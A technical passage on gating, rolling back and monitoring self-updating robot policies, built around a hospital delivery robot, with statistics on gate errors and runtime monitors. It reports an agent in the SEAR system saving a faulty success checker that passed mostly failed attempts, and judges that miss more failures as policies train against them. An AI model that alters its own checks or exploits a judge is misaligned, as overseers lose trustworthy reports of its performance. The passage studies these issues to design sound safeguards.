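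Falling back to the old policy is also less reliable for a robot that drives than for a robot arm. An arm can pick up a dropped cup, but after a wrong turn the old policy has to continue from wherever the candidate left the robot. The candidate should therefore pass stored safety tasks before it controls a real delivery.

### What verification gained

Zhang and colleagues compared three systems on ten simulated tasks. Each had 100 working episodes per task, followed by 50 held-out tests.

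| System | Mean held-out success (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 64.8 |
| New policy trained every 30 episodes, installed without verification | 65.8 |
| ROBO-COP, with verification | 73.8 |

ROBO-COP rejected 5 of 12 candidates. On three of the four tasks where it rejected the first candidate, the system without verification ended below the frozen one.

The gate doesn't account for the whole eight-point difference, because ROBO-COP also chose when to train. Each system ran only once per task, so chance also affected the results. On the four tasks where ROBO-COP ended with its original policy, it still beat the frozen system by 5.5 points, which a better policy can't explain. Without one block-sorting task, its overall lead over the frozen system falls from nine points to four.

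Passing the gate didn't guarantee an improvement. ROBO-COP adopted an update on six tasks, and on three of them it finished 6, 14 and 18 points below the frozen system.

Zhang and colleagues tested ROBO-COP on a physical robot with three tasks and 20 held-out tests each. On one task, it adopted an update and succeeded in 70% of tests, compared with 35% for the frozen system. On another, it rejected an update, and both systems succeeded in 40%. On the third, it skipped training. When the researchers trained a new policy anyway and installed it without verification, it succeeded in 20% of tests, compared with 40% for the original policy.

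That is 4 successes against 8. If the update had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 30% of the time. This candidate also never went through the gate, so the result mainly supports the decision not to train.

### Notes about the old policy

ROBO-COP's orchestrator keeps notes on what has worked. If the old policy kept failing to grasp a red block, the notes may include an instruction to use a scripted motion instead. If the orchestrator follows this instruction after an update, it never calls the new policy for that grasp, so it gets no evidence that the policy has improved. Similarly, if an update is rejected and the old policy is restored, the orchestrator would apply its notes about the rejected candidate's failures to the old policy.

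After a candidate policy is adopted or rejected, ROBO-COP rewrites references to the candidate so that they name the policy in service. It also marks as unverified any advice against using the policy, so that later episodes can test that advice again. It doesn't mark favourable notes, which can be just as out of date. For the hospital robot, keeping the note "the policy handles glass doors well" after an update could be dangerous. A note about where the lift is can stay, because it doesn't depend on the policy.

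Notes can also do harm when the policy never changes. On the block-sorting task, the frozen system succeeded in 61% of its working episodes but only 6% of the tests afterwards. Only its notes had changed, so they are the likely cause. Changes to memory therefore need a gate as well. This applies to agents like the one in *EvolveNav* (2026), a navigation agent that reviews every episode and adds new rules to its memory without changing any parameters.

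### How often a short gate is wrong

Suppose the policy in service succeeds 60% of the time, and the gate accepts any candidate that succeeds in at least 5 of 10 trials. These thresholds are illustrative, though ROBO-COP's trial period on the physical robot was also ten episodes. A candidate with a true success rate of $p$ passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

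A longer gate could use 100 trials and require 50 successes.

| Gate result | 10 trials, at least 5 successes | 100 trials, at least 50 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a candidate that really succeeds 40% of the time | 0.37 | 0.027 |
| Accepts a candidate that really succeeds 50% of the time | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Rejects an equally good candidate (60%) | 0.17 | 0.017 |

The longer gate classifies the 40% and 60% candidates correctly much more often, but it still accepts a 50% candidate about half the time because the bar is set at 50%. A developer who wants to exclude a ten-point loss needs a higher bar as well as more trials.

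The chance of wrongly accepting an update grows as the robot keeps proposing them. If it produces a candidate with a 40% success rate every night, the ten-trial gate has a 90% chance of accepting at least one within five nights. The 100-trial gate has a 56% chance of doing so within 30 nights.

Checking many skills can instead make the gate reject good candidates. With 12 skills and ten separate trials for each, an equally good candidate would pass every check only 11% of the time. With 100 trials per skill, it would pass 82% of the time, but the gate would need 1,200 trials, or 40 days of deliveries for the hospital robot. Most would have to take place in simulation.

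The best score among several candidates can be misleading too. If ten candidates each have a 60% success rate, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them succeeds on 8 or more of 10 test tasks. The winner therefore needs another test on tasks that were not used to choose it.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes an automated system for improving robot policies that tests a candidate again if it wins narrowly. The system promotes a candidate immediately only if its gain is at least 1.5 times the half-width of a 95% interval. If the old policy succeeds in 60 of 100 trials and the new one in 70 of 100, the half-width is about 13 percentage points, so immediate promotion would require a gain of about 20 points. Because the gain is only 10 points, the system compares the two policies again, with both attempting the same episodes.

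### A gate that accepts nothing

A strict gate can also stop a robot from learning. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, study a gate that limits the total chance of ever accepting a bad update to $\delta$. It gives update number $t$ a share of this chance:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the first update gets about 3% and the thirtieth about 0.003%. The gate accepts an update if the trials show that it meets every requirement, rejects it if they show that it breaks one, and otherwise defers the decision.

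The number of trials depends heavily on the statistical method. Suppose the gate makes three comparisons and allows a loss of 5 points on old skills. A method that uses only the range of possible scores needs 4,229 pairs of trials per comparison to clear a skill that hasn't changed at all. A method that counts how often the two policies get different results needs only 117. If no results differ, the general formula for the second method is

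$$n \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha_t}{4m}$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons and $\epsilon$ is the allowed loss. For the hospital robot, with 12 comparisons and a 3-point margin, this gives 242 pairs per comparison on the first night and 466 on the thirtieth.

Ma and Wu tried both methods in a simple simulation of pushing tasks, with 2,000 test episodes for each update. The range-based gate accepted no updates, so the learner finished at 31.4% success, the same as a frozen policy. The gate that counted differences reached 59.6%, but it adopted no suitable update in 60% of the rounds that offered one. A learner that rehearsed old tasks and adopted every update reached 100%, because rehearsal protected its old skills. Adopting every update without rehearsal gave 28.1%. A developer should report how many good updates the gate rejected as well as how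 many bad ones it accepted.

The gate also needs a suitable policy to compare updates against. The hospital robot's specification uses the released policy, but success on one ward could then rise from 30% at release to 90%, fall to 26%, and still be within 5 points of the released policy. Ma and Wu therefore raise the reference for a skill whenever a test shows that the new policy is at least as good as the old reference. The reference never falls, which also prevents small losses from building up.

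### Updates made at every step

A gate can't test updates one by one if the robot makes them while moving. Suppose a robot updates its policy 18 times during one delivery. At ten trials per update, it would need 180 test deliveries, or six days of work, to approve the changes from that delivery. The policy would also have to stay fixed during each test, so the robot could no longer adapt at every step. Software can still run a fast check between steps, such as clipping parameters to a certified region, but this doesn't measure how often the robot succeeds.

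| Option | What the developer can test | What the robot gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Batch the updates | One candidate per night | Learning during the day |
| Reset after each episode | The released policy and its update rule, before release | What it learned on earlier deliveries |
| Reset after each building | Streams as long as one stay | What it learned there, if it returns |
| Adapt only on a detected shift | A few candidates, each after a known change | Improvement in places that seem familiar |

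Batching suits the hospital robot best because it already updates at night. But one bad record can spoil a batch, so if a candidate fails, the developer could split the day's records in two and test each half. *Navigent* (2026) describes a navigation agent that uses completed training episodes to refine its own prompts and error-checking code offline. The chosen version stays fixed during navigation, while the agent's memory of what it has observed keeps changing.

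*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that learn from their own work, describes another system that updates in batches, RSI-Nav. It writes instructions for unlabelled routes, filters them, and retrains after each batch. Its success rate on R2R-CE rose from 52.9% to 68.6% in simulation.

Resetting after every episode makes the gate unnecessary in service, because the robot starts each delivery from the same policy. If the robot resets only when it leaves a building, errors can accumulate while it is there. The hospital robot never leaves its building, so it would have to reset on a schedule or after construction work.

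A robot that adapts only when it detects a shift produces fewer candidate updates, but it won't adapt if its detector misses a change. *EvoNav-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with rooms that change over time, includes a simple agent that revises an object's stored location only after going there and finding the object missing. This trigger is easy to test, but it would go off wrongly if the object were there and the robot failed to detect it in the camera image.

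Poor performance can also trigger training. ROBO-COP never trained on the three tasks where the frozen system already succeeded in 80% to 96% of working episodes. The system that trained on a schedule did so nine times on those tasks, with no net gain.

### When a model judges the trials

A gate requires a record of which trials succeeded. Asking a porter after every delivery takes a lot of staff time, so a developer may use a vision-language model to judge success from the final camera image. If the model labels failed trials as successes, a bad candidate update can pass no matter how many trials are run.

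In SEAR, a simulated system described in the same review, an agent saved a faulty success checker. Of the 699 later attempts the checker accepted as successful, 91% had actually failed. That run ended with a 4.6% success rate, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs without the checker.

A judge can also miss a larger share of failures as the robot improves. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, tested a fixed judge on a simulated arm that placed a cube in a tray. They trained the arm on the simulator's true results, so the judge did not influence what the arm learned. The arm's success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some failures, the arm kept holding the cube above the tray floor. The judge accepted 31.1% of these failures before training and 50.0% after it.

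The remaining failures more often had the cube below the tray's rim, which hid the gap underneath from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with it above. Because failures had become rare, the share of all attempts that the judge wrongly accepted still fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. A delivery robot could cause a similar problem by stopping just outside the right room, where the final image looks almost the same as one from inside.

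A gate can choose the worse policy if the judge errs more often on one policy than on the other. Suppose the old policy succeeds 60% of the time and the judge counts 10% of its failures as successes, so its measured success rate is 64%. The candidate succeeds only 50% of the time, but the judge counts 30% of its failures as successes, so its measured rate is 65%. The gate would choose the candidate, and more trials would only increase the statistical confidence in that choice.

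The developer should therefore have people label a sample of accepted trials from each policy. If they find no mistakes in 100, the true error rate among accepted trials could still be about 3%. The developer must also repeat the check as the policy changes. Wan and colleagues explain that a judge's calibration can fail once a policy trains against it, because training moves the policy towards cases the judge gets wrong. They suggest giving the trials that the original judge accepted to judges not used in training, and reporting how many they reject.

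ROBO-COP's reviewer doesn't count an uncertain result as a success. But the same language model runs the orchestrator, decides when to train and reviews the candidate, so one flaw in the model could affect all three. The numerical check on approved skills is weaker still, because it can count a call as finished just because the arm stops moving. A similar check on a navigation robot could count a run as finished when the robot stops in the wrong room.

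The learner must not be able to change the test that decides whether its updates are accepted. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that meets this condition, requires fresh test cases, and rejects any update that only ties with the current version. Rejecting ties makes sense for a robot too, since an update with no measurable benefit still adds some risk.

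### What a rollback needs

Restoring the old parameters may not be enough to undo a bad update, because the old policy may not work with newer notes or software. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore recommends restoring a set of versions known to work together. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly recommends assessing the policy together with its image processing, monitor and backup controller. The hospital robot's specification already covers parameters, stored feedback and thresholds, but each saved version should also include the notes and identify the filter and monitor tested with them.

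Each version also needs a record of its origin. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents that revise their own task templates and recovery rules, gives every candidate a change record. This record lists the part that changes, the episodes that prompted the change, the intended effect, and the version to restore if something goes wrong. The design excludes weight updates made during use, but a developer could keep the same record for a nightly update.

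The logs should be complete enough to repeat an update. To test this, the team can apply the update rule to Monday's policy and log, and check that the result matches Tuesday's policy. If it doesn't, the log may lack a random seed or a software version. With a complete log, the developer can remove one porter's wrong answers and rebuild every later version without them. The rebuilt policy still has to pass the gate, because the remaining records come from routes that the bad policy chose.

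Camera images take up most of the space in the log. With 30 deliveries a day, 55 actions per delivery and one 200-kilobyte image per action, the log grows by about 120 gigabytes a year. The images will show patients, so the hospital also has to decide who may see them and when to delete them.

Before release, the team should rehearse rolling back to the frozen policy. It could trigger a rollback halfway through an update, or while the robot is in a busy corridor, and then check that all the released files have been restored and the stored feedback deleted. The robot should stop somewhere safe before switching, because the frozen policy has no record of a route that another policy started.

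Ma and Wu note that an old version may no longer suit the environment when it is restored. If the hospital has moved a ward since release, the frozen policy may fail too. The team should retest that policy after building work and, if it fails, keep the robot parked until another version passes.

A rollback restores the software but can't undo an injury or a ruined blood sample, so the safety filter and trial limits must be in place before a candidate update first controls the robot.

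## How can a decline be noticed when nobody labels the robot's decisions?

An update can pass its acceptance gate and still perform badly later, because the building changes or because the tests missed a weakness. Nobody checks every turn the robot takes in use, so the developer needs a monitor, a component that tracks the running system and raises an alarm when it crosses a stated limit.

The test team has to measure the monitor's errors before release, because the hospital robot's safety case rests on the claim that staff can find and undo a harmful change in time. If the monitor misses half of all harmful changes, that claim is false, however well the rollback works. Frequent false alarms are also a problem, because porters may start to ignore the alarms. Suppose a harmful change occurs in one week out of 50, the monitor catches 90% of these changes, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of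 the other weeks. Only about 27% of its alarms are then real.

### The average error of a changing model

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed a monitor for image classifiers that adapt without labels. It tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate of whichever version was in use at each step:

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k)$$

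Here $p_k$ is the model after $k$ updates, and $R_k(p_k)$ is its chance of giving a wrong answer on the data that arrive at step $k$. The limit is the released model's error rate on familiar data plus a tolerance $\epsilon$, which was 5 percentage points in most of the experiments.

Neither error rate is known exactly, so the monitor uses a cautious bound for each. An upper bound $U$ on the released model's error comes from labelled examples collected before release. A lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk changes with every step. The monitor raises an alarm when

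$$L_t > U + \epsilon$$

If the released model got 10% of the labelled examples wrong, $U$ might be 15%, which puts the limit at 20%. If the measured running error is 24% with a margin of 5 points, $L_t$ is 19%, which is below the limit, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the error stays at 24% while more data reduce the margin to 3 points, $L_t$ rises to 21% and the monitor raises the alarm.

Because the monitor checks its bound after every step, it takes $L_t$ from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a stated probability. With the paper's settings, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%. A developer could set a lower limit, but alarms for real declines would then come later.

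### Replacing the labels with uncertainty

A robot in use has no labels, so it can't calculate $L_t$ from its errors. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty instead, defined as 1 minus the probability of its preferred answer. The monitor flags every decision whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The true error rate is then

$$\text{error} = \text{flagged} - \text{flagged but right} + \text{unflagged but wrong}$$

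The monitor can count only the decisions it flags. To estimate the minimum share of decisions that are wrong, it takes the share it flagged and subtracts the share that were flagged but right, as measured on the labelled examples before release. It leaves out wrong decisions that were not flagged. If the monitor flags 30% of decisions in the hospital, and 6% of decisions before release were flagged but right, its estimated minimum is 24%, minus a statistical margin.

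This conclusion is sound only if the share of decisions that are flagged but right in use is no larger than the same share before release plus the share that are unflagged but wrong in use. A dim new ward could break this condition by making the robot hesitate before correct moves. If 30% of decisions are flagged, 14% are flagged but right and 2% are unflagged but wrong, the true error rate is 18%. The monitor would still calculate 24% and could raise a false alarm. Checking the condition requires labels from the place of use, which the robot lacks.

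Confident mistakes make the assumption easier to satisfy, because they increase the share of decisions that are unflagged but wrong. But a policy that was certain and wrong at every junction would produce no flags and no alarm. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) similarly defines the task for another kind of monitor as limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, then looking for a monitor that reacts quickly.

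The threshold must also be reset after every update, because adaptation changes the model's overall confidence. The monitor runs the updated model on the labelled examples and picks the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The main experiments used 1,000 examples. With 100, the alarm came slightly later when conditions worsened gradually, and at about the same time otherwise. The hospital robot could reset its threshold at night using stored decisions.

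### Tests on image classifiers

The experiments covered noisy photographs, school portraits from later decades than the training portraits, and satellite images from later years. Several adaptation methods, including TENT and SAR, updated the classifiers. On photographs with the strongest noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 800 images (25 batches of 32) for every method. It raised no alarm on clean photographs or on the satellite images, where the error rose but stayed below the limit. When the noise increased gradually, the monitor raised an alarm only a little later than one that used the true labels.

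Schirmer and colleagues also induced a collapse by running TENT with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy photographs. The classifier soon gave every image the same label, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. This is encouraging because a collapsed model can be very confident. The labelled examples probably helped, because a collapsed model gets nearly all of them wrong, so the best threshold flags almost everything.

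The monitor failed with methods that adapt only a classifier's last layer. These methods rescale that layer at each update, which left the classifier's uncertainty nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so the monitor raised no alarm under severe noise. The distance between an image's features and the nearest class worked better as a warning signal. A developer therefore needs to know the update rule before choosing the signal.

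All of these results concern classification, where one image has one correct label. Nobody in these experiments monitored a robot.

### How long an alarm can take

An average over the whole stream reacts slowly to a sudden failure. After 900 decisions with a 10% error rate, the robot has made 90 errors. If the error rate then jumps to 60%, the average after $n$ further decisions is

$$\frac{90 + 0.6n}{900 + n}$$

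This passes a limit of 20% only when $n$ is greater than 225. By then the robot has made about 135 more wrong decisions. The alarm comes even later because it goes off only when the lower bound, not the average, passes the limit. If the bound is 3 points below the average, the alarm takes 317 decisions.

A route on a viewpoint graph takes about five moves, so 225 decisions amount to 45 deliveries, or a day and a half of work for the hospital robot. If the monitor scores whole deliveries instead of single decisions, the delay is more than a week. A long good record also lengthens the delay. After 9,000 decisions at 10% error, it would take more than 2,250 bad decisions to push the average past the limit.

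One remedy is to average the errors over only recent decisions. With a window of 100 decisions, the average passes 20% after about 21 decisions at the higher error rate. But the average over a short window can pass 20% by chance. If the true error rate stays at 10%, more than 20 errors occur in about 0.08% of windows. At 150 decisions a day, that is roughly one false alarm every two years, counting only windows that don't overlap. A window of 50 halves the delay but produces about ten false alarms a year.

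The developer can also restart the monitor, for example at each monthly reset of the policy. This removes the good record that would hide a sudden failure, but also any evidence of a slow decline. Each restart also begins a new test with its own chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at 20% each could have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly chance at 20%, each monthly test could have only about a 1.7% chance of a false alarm, which would again delay the alarms.

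Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may take too long to detect a decline where late detection is much worse than a false alarm. In such cases, they suggest accepting a weaker limit on false alarms, such as a minimum average time between them.

### Why navigation strains this method

The guarantee assumes independent data, and a robot's decisions aren't independent. After one wrong turn, the robot may make five uncertain decisions in the wrong wing, and the monitor would count one mistake as several pieces of evidence.

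In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) showed how much dependence can matter in time-series forecasting. Each forecast covered 96 future steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values later used to check them. In a simulation where nothing had gone wrong, the monitor should have raised an alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when each forecast was checked against fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guaranteed limit on false alarms for a model that didn't learn, but only reduced false alarms, without guaranteeing the limit, for a model that did.

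The hospital robot could similarly use one score per delivery instead of one per move. That would remove the dependence between scores within a route, but not between deliveries that pass the same glass door. The monitor would also have about a fifth as many scores.

Entropy minimisation causes a more basic problem, because it raises the confidence that the monitor relies on. In the earlier junction example, five updates cut the uncertainty from 0.50 to 0.12, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the decision before the updates but not after. Adjusting the threshold on stored examples corrects for a general rise in confidence, but not for a rise that occurs only in the hospital's basement if none of the stored examples resemble the basement.

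Uncertainty also depends on the number of available moves. A policy that gives every move the same probability has an uncertainty of 0.5 at a junction with two moves and 0.875 at one with eight. A single threshold could therefore flag every large lobby and no narrow corridor. The monitor would need to adjust for the number of moves, as FETA does when it scales entropy.

Successful adaptation can also hide a change. In the study by Han and colleagues, the adapting forecaster adjusted to a lasting change in conditions within 96 steps, while the frozen model's errors remained high. A robot that learned to cope with a dirty lens would stop showing signs of trouble, so nobody would know to clean the lens. Running the frozen policy on the same images, without letting it steer, would still show that conditions had changed, but not whether the adapted policy was failing.

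### Signals that don't depend on confidence

A navigation team could adapt the stored-image check that Hwang and colleagues use to detect collapse by storing 100 junctions, with left, right and straight ahead each correct at 30 and stopping correct at 10. If an updated policy goes straight ahead at 95 of them, something is wrong. The team can tell because it knows the mix of correct answers. In live data, as *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains, a run of similar predictions may mean that the model has collapsed or that the data are one-sided. A robot that delivers to one ward all morning, for example, has one-sided data. *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (2026) proposes another signal, the flipping of predicted labels, and reports that it reliably indicates lost performance over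 long periods.

None of these signals would reveal a robot that has confidently learned to take medicine to the wrong ward. Somebody has to check some deliveries to catch that mistake. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies when to request human labels for an adapting model if only a limited number are available. A monitor should choose at least some deliveries at random, because checking only the uncertain ones would miss confident mistakes.

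A few checked deliveries can be enough if the monitor treats them as bets, like the sequential tests used to compare policies. Let the limit be a 20% failure rate. The monitor starts with a score of 1, triples it after each failure and halves it after each success. If the chance of failure is exactly 20%, the average factor is

$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$$

As in those tests, the score therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Three failures at the start raise it to 27 and trigger an alarm. If the failure rate were 60% from the start, the alarm would take roughly nine checked deliveries, or three days at three checks a day.

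This bet requires the chance of failure on each delivery, given everything that has happened so far, to be at most 20%, but the deliveries don't have to be independent. A ward where the robot has always failed 30% of the time would exceed the 20% limit even if the robot hadn't got worse, so difficult wards need their own limits.

Earlier successes also lower the score. After ten successes in a row it is about 0.001, and the monitor would need ten failures in a row to raise an alarm. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that can open new betting accounts as the system runs and raises an alarm when the accounts' combined value is high enough. An account opened after a run of successes hasn't lost any of its stake to them, but it starts with only part of the total.

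Some evidence of a decline can be collected without relying on the robot's confidence or on a person. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the example of recording whether a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. The hospital robot could check this after every movement.

### Monitoring a learned barrier certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the AutoSafe team) applies the same kind of bet to a barrier function $B$ learned from data. $B$ should be at least 1 outside the safe set and should not rise on average while the robot works. If both conditions hold and $B$ starts at 0.05, the robot has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe set. But a function learned from limited data may be wrong, or a worn motor may make it wrong later.

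The monitor updates a score $M$, which starts at 1, after each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\bigl(1 + \lambda_t (B_{t+1} - B_t)\bigr)$$

It sets the stake $\lambda_t$ from earlier observations. The basic rule is to raise an alarm when $M$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm in one episode.

With the simplest stake, $\lambda_t = 1/B_t$, $M$ equals the current value of $B$ divided by its starting value. If $B$ falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and then rises to 0.20, $M$ is only 2. The paper's adaptive stake is zero while recent changes are mostly downward. If it stayed at zero for the whole fall and then at its maximum throughout the rise, $M$ would reach 10, enough for an alarm with $\alpha = 0.1$.

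The guarantee covers one episode, during which the policy and the barrier function stay fixed, so it suits a robot that updates at night but not one that updates while driving. With $\alpha = 5\%$, 900 deliveries could produce up to 45 false alarms on average. The developer could keep the chance of any false alarm over all 900 at 5% by raising the threshold from 20 to 18,000, but the monitor would then be much slower to detect a decline.

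The main robot test used a simulated arm controlled by a large pre-trained policy that turns images and instructions into movements. The arm counted as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. Cao and colleagues ran three tasks from ten starting positions with each of six faults, for 180 faulty runs. When an alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

| Fault (30 runs each) | Runs with an alarm | Left workspace, no stop | Left workspace, with stop | Left workspace, updated policy |
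|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated 90° | 24 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Commands rotated 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Commands rotated 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| Rotated 90°, small commands ignored | 24 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant push of 10 newtons | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant push of 25 newtons | 24 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 137 | 83 | 19 | 1 |

The stop reduced the number of runs that left the workspace from 83 to 19. Some of the remaining 19 left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the stop. The arm completed 12 tasks without the stop and 10 with it. Both of the lost tasks were under the weaker push, which never took the arm out of the workspace.

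The later update restored most of the arm's ability to work. The researchers used three extra runs per task and fault to estimate how the arm now responded to commands, then corrected the policy's motor commands to match. The arm then completed 101 of the 180 runs, left the workspace once and raised 33 alarms. The update did not retrain the large network, so it is weak evidence about updates that change a navigator's choice of route.

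These results came from a version of the monitor designed to raise alarms early. Its threshold started at about 3.7 and rose to 10, and its guarantee limited false alarms to at most 27% of fault-free episodes. A constant threshold of 10 lowered that limit to 10%, but 40 faulty runs left the workspace despite the stop. There were no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

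An alarm means that the certificate has lost support, not necessarily that the robot is in danger. In one test with a simulated oscillator, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none left the safe set. A robot can also leave the safe set without an alarm, while $B$ behaves as the certificate allows. The monitor for the arm received 134 exact measurements from the simulator, including the positions of objects. A hospital robot would have to estimate such values from its sensors, and errors in those estimates could hide a fault or look like one.

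A fault may also affect only one place. In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot slips on a quarter of its steps, and more often on a steep section. Evidence from the rest of the route can dilute the evidence from the slope. Their monitor can give more weight to recent observations and nearby positions, which helped it detect local problems. This could help detect when a hospital ramp becomes slippery after cleaning.

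### Testing the monitor with planted faults

During a test, the team knows the right answer to every instruction and the moment at which each fault begins. It can therefore measure what the monitor will have to work out without labels. The limits for the hospital robot could be:

| Planted change | Signal under test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Drive commands turned by 10 degrees | Distance to obstacles, compared with the prediction | Alarm within 5 seconds |
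| A policy that never selects stop | Stored junctions | Alarm before the next delivery |
| A policy that confidently confuses two wards | Randomly checked deliveries | Alarm within three days |
| Success falling by one point a day | Average over several weeks | Alarm before a loss of 10 points |
| A lens that slowly gets dirty | The frozen policy's uncertainty | Alarm within two days |
| New paint and twice as many visitors, with no loss of success | All signals | No alarm |

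The ward fault may show that three random checks a day are too few. If only one delivery in ten goes to those wards, the team can expect to check about one such delivery every three days. The developer would then have to check more deliveries to those wards or give each medicine box a code that the receiving ward scans.

The team should plant each fault early in some streams and late in others. A monitor that averages over the whole stream may take far longer to detect a collapse on day 28 than on day 2, because about four weeks of good data dominate the average. The faults should also include policies that are wrong with high confidence, since testing only policies that are uncertain when wrong would make an uncertainty monitor look better than it is.

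A monitor that detects the fault in all ten of ten faulty streams could still miss about a quarter of such faults. As with collision-free streams, the team needs 59 detections in a row to show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 20. Likewise, 59 healthy streams in a row without an alarm supports a limit of one in 20 on the share of healthy streams that raise a false alarm. The team should also record how many wrong deliveries or near misses occurred before each alarm, because an alarm raised after a collision counts as a detection but comes too late to prevent it.

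### What the robot does after an alarm

The right response depends on the signal. If the robot keeps ending up closer to obstacles than predicted, it should stop. Returning to the frozen policy wouldn't help, because that policy would use the same faulty wheels. If deliveries are going to the wrong ward but the robot moves normally, it can finish its current movement, park somewhere safe and restore the frozen policy. If the signals conflict, or if the frozen policy also does badly, the robot should stay parked and call a person.

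In every case the robot should stop learning at once and keep its logs, because otherwise it may adapt to the fault and erase the evidence. It also needs a rule for when nobody answers the call, such as contacting a second person after five minutes.

Responding to a suspected decline can itself do harm. In the forecasting study by Han and colleagues, some responses made predictions worse or acted too often on clean data. But *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* found that even unnecessary resets helped image classifiers over long periods, because they interrupted biased updates. For the hospital robot, an unnecessary return to the frozen policy would usually erase some recent learning, while an emergency stop in front of a bed could block urgent care. The test team should therefore trigger false alarms on purpose, in busy corridors and during deliveries, and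 count the harm they cause.

The monitor also needs a separate test with the frozen policy in control. Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption behind the uncertainty monitor failed throughout one stream of very noisy images when the model didn't adapt, because the threshold never changed. The hospital robot could have the same problem after a rollback, so staff should check more deliveries by hand until they know how well the frozen policy is performing.
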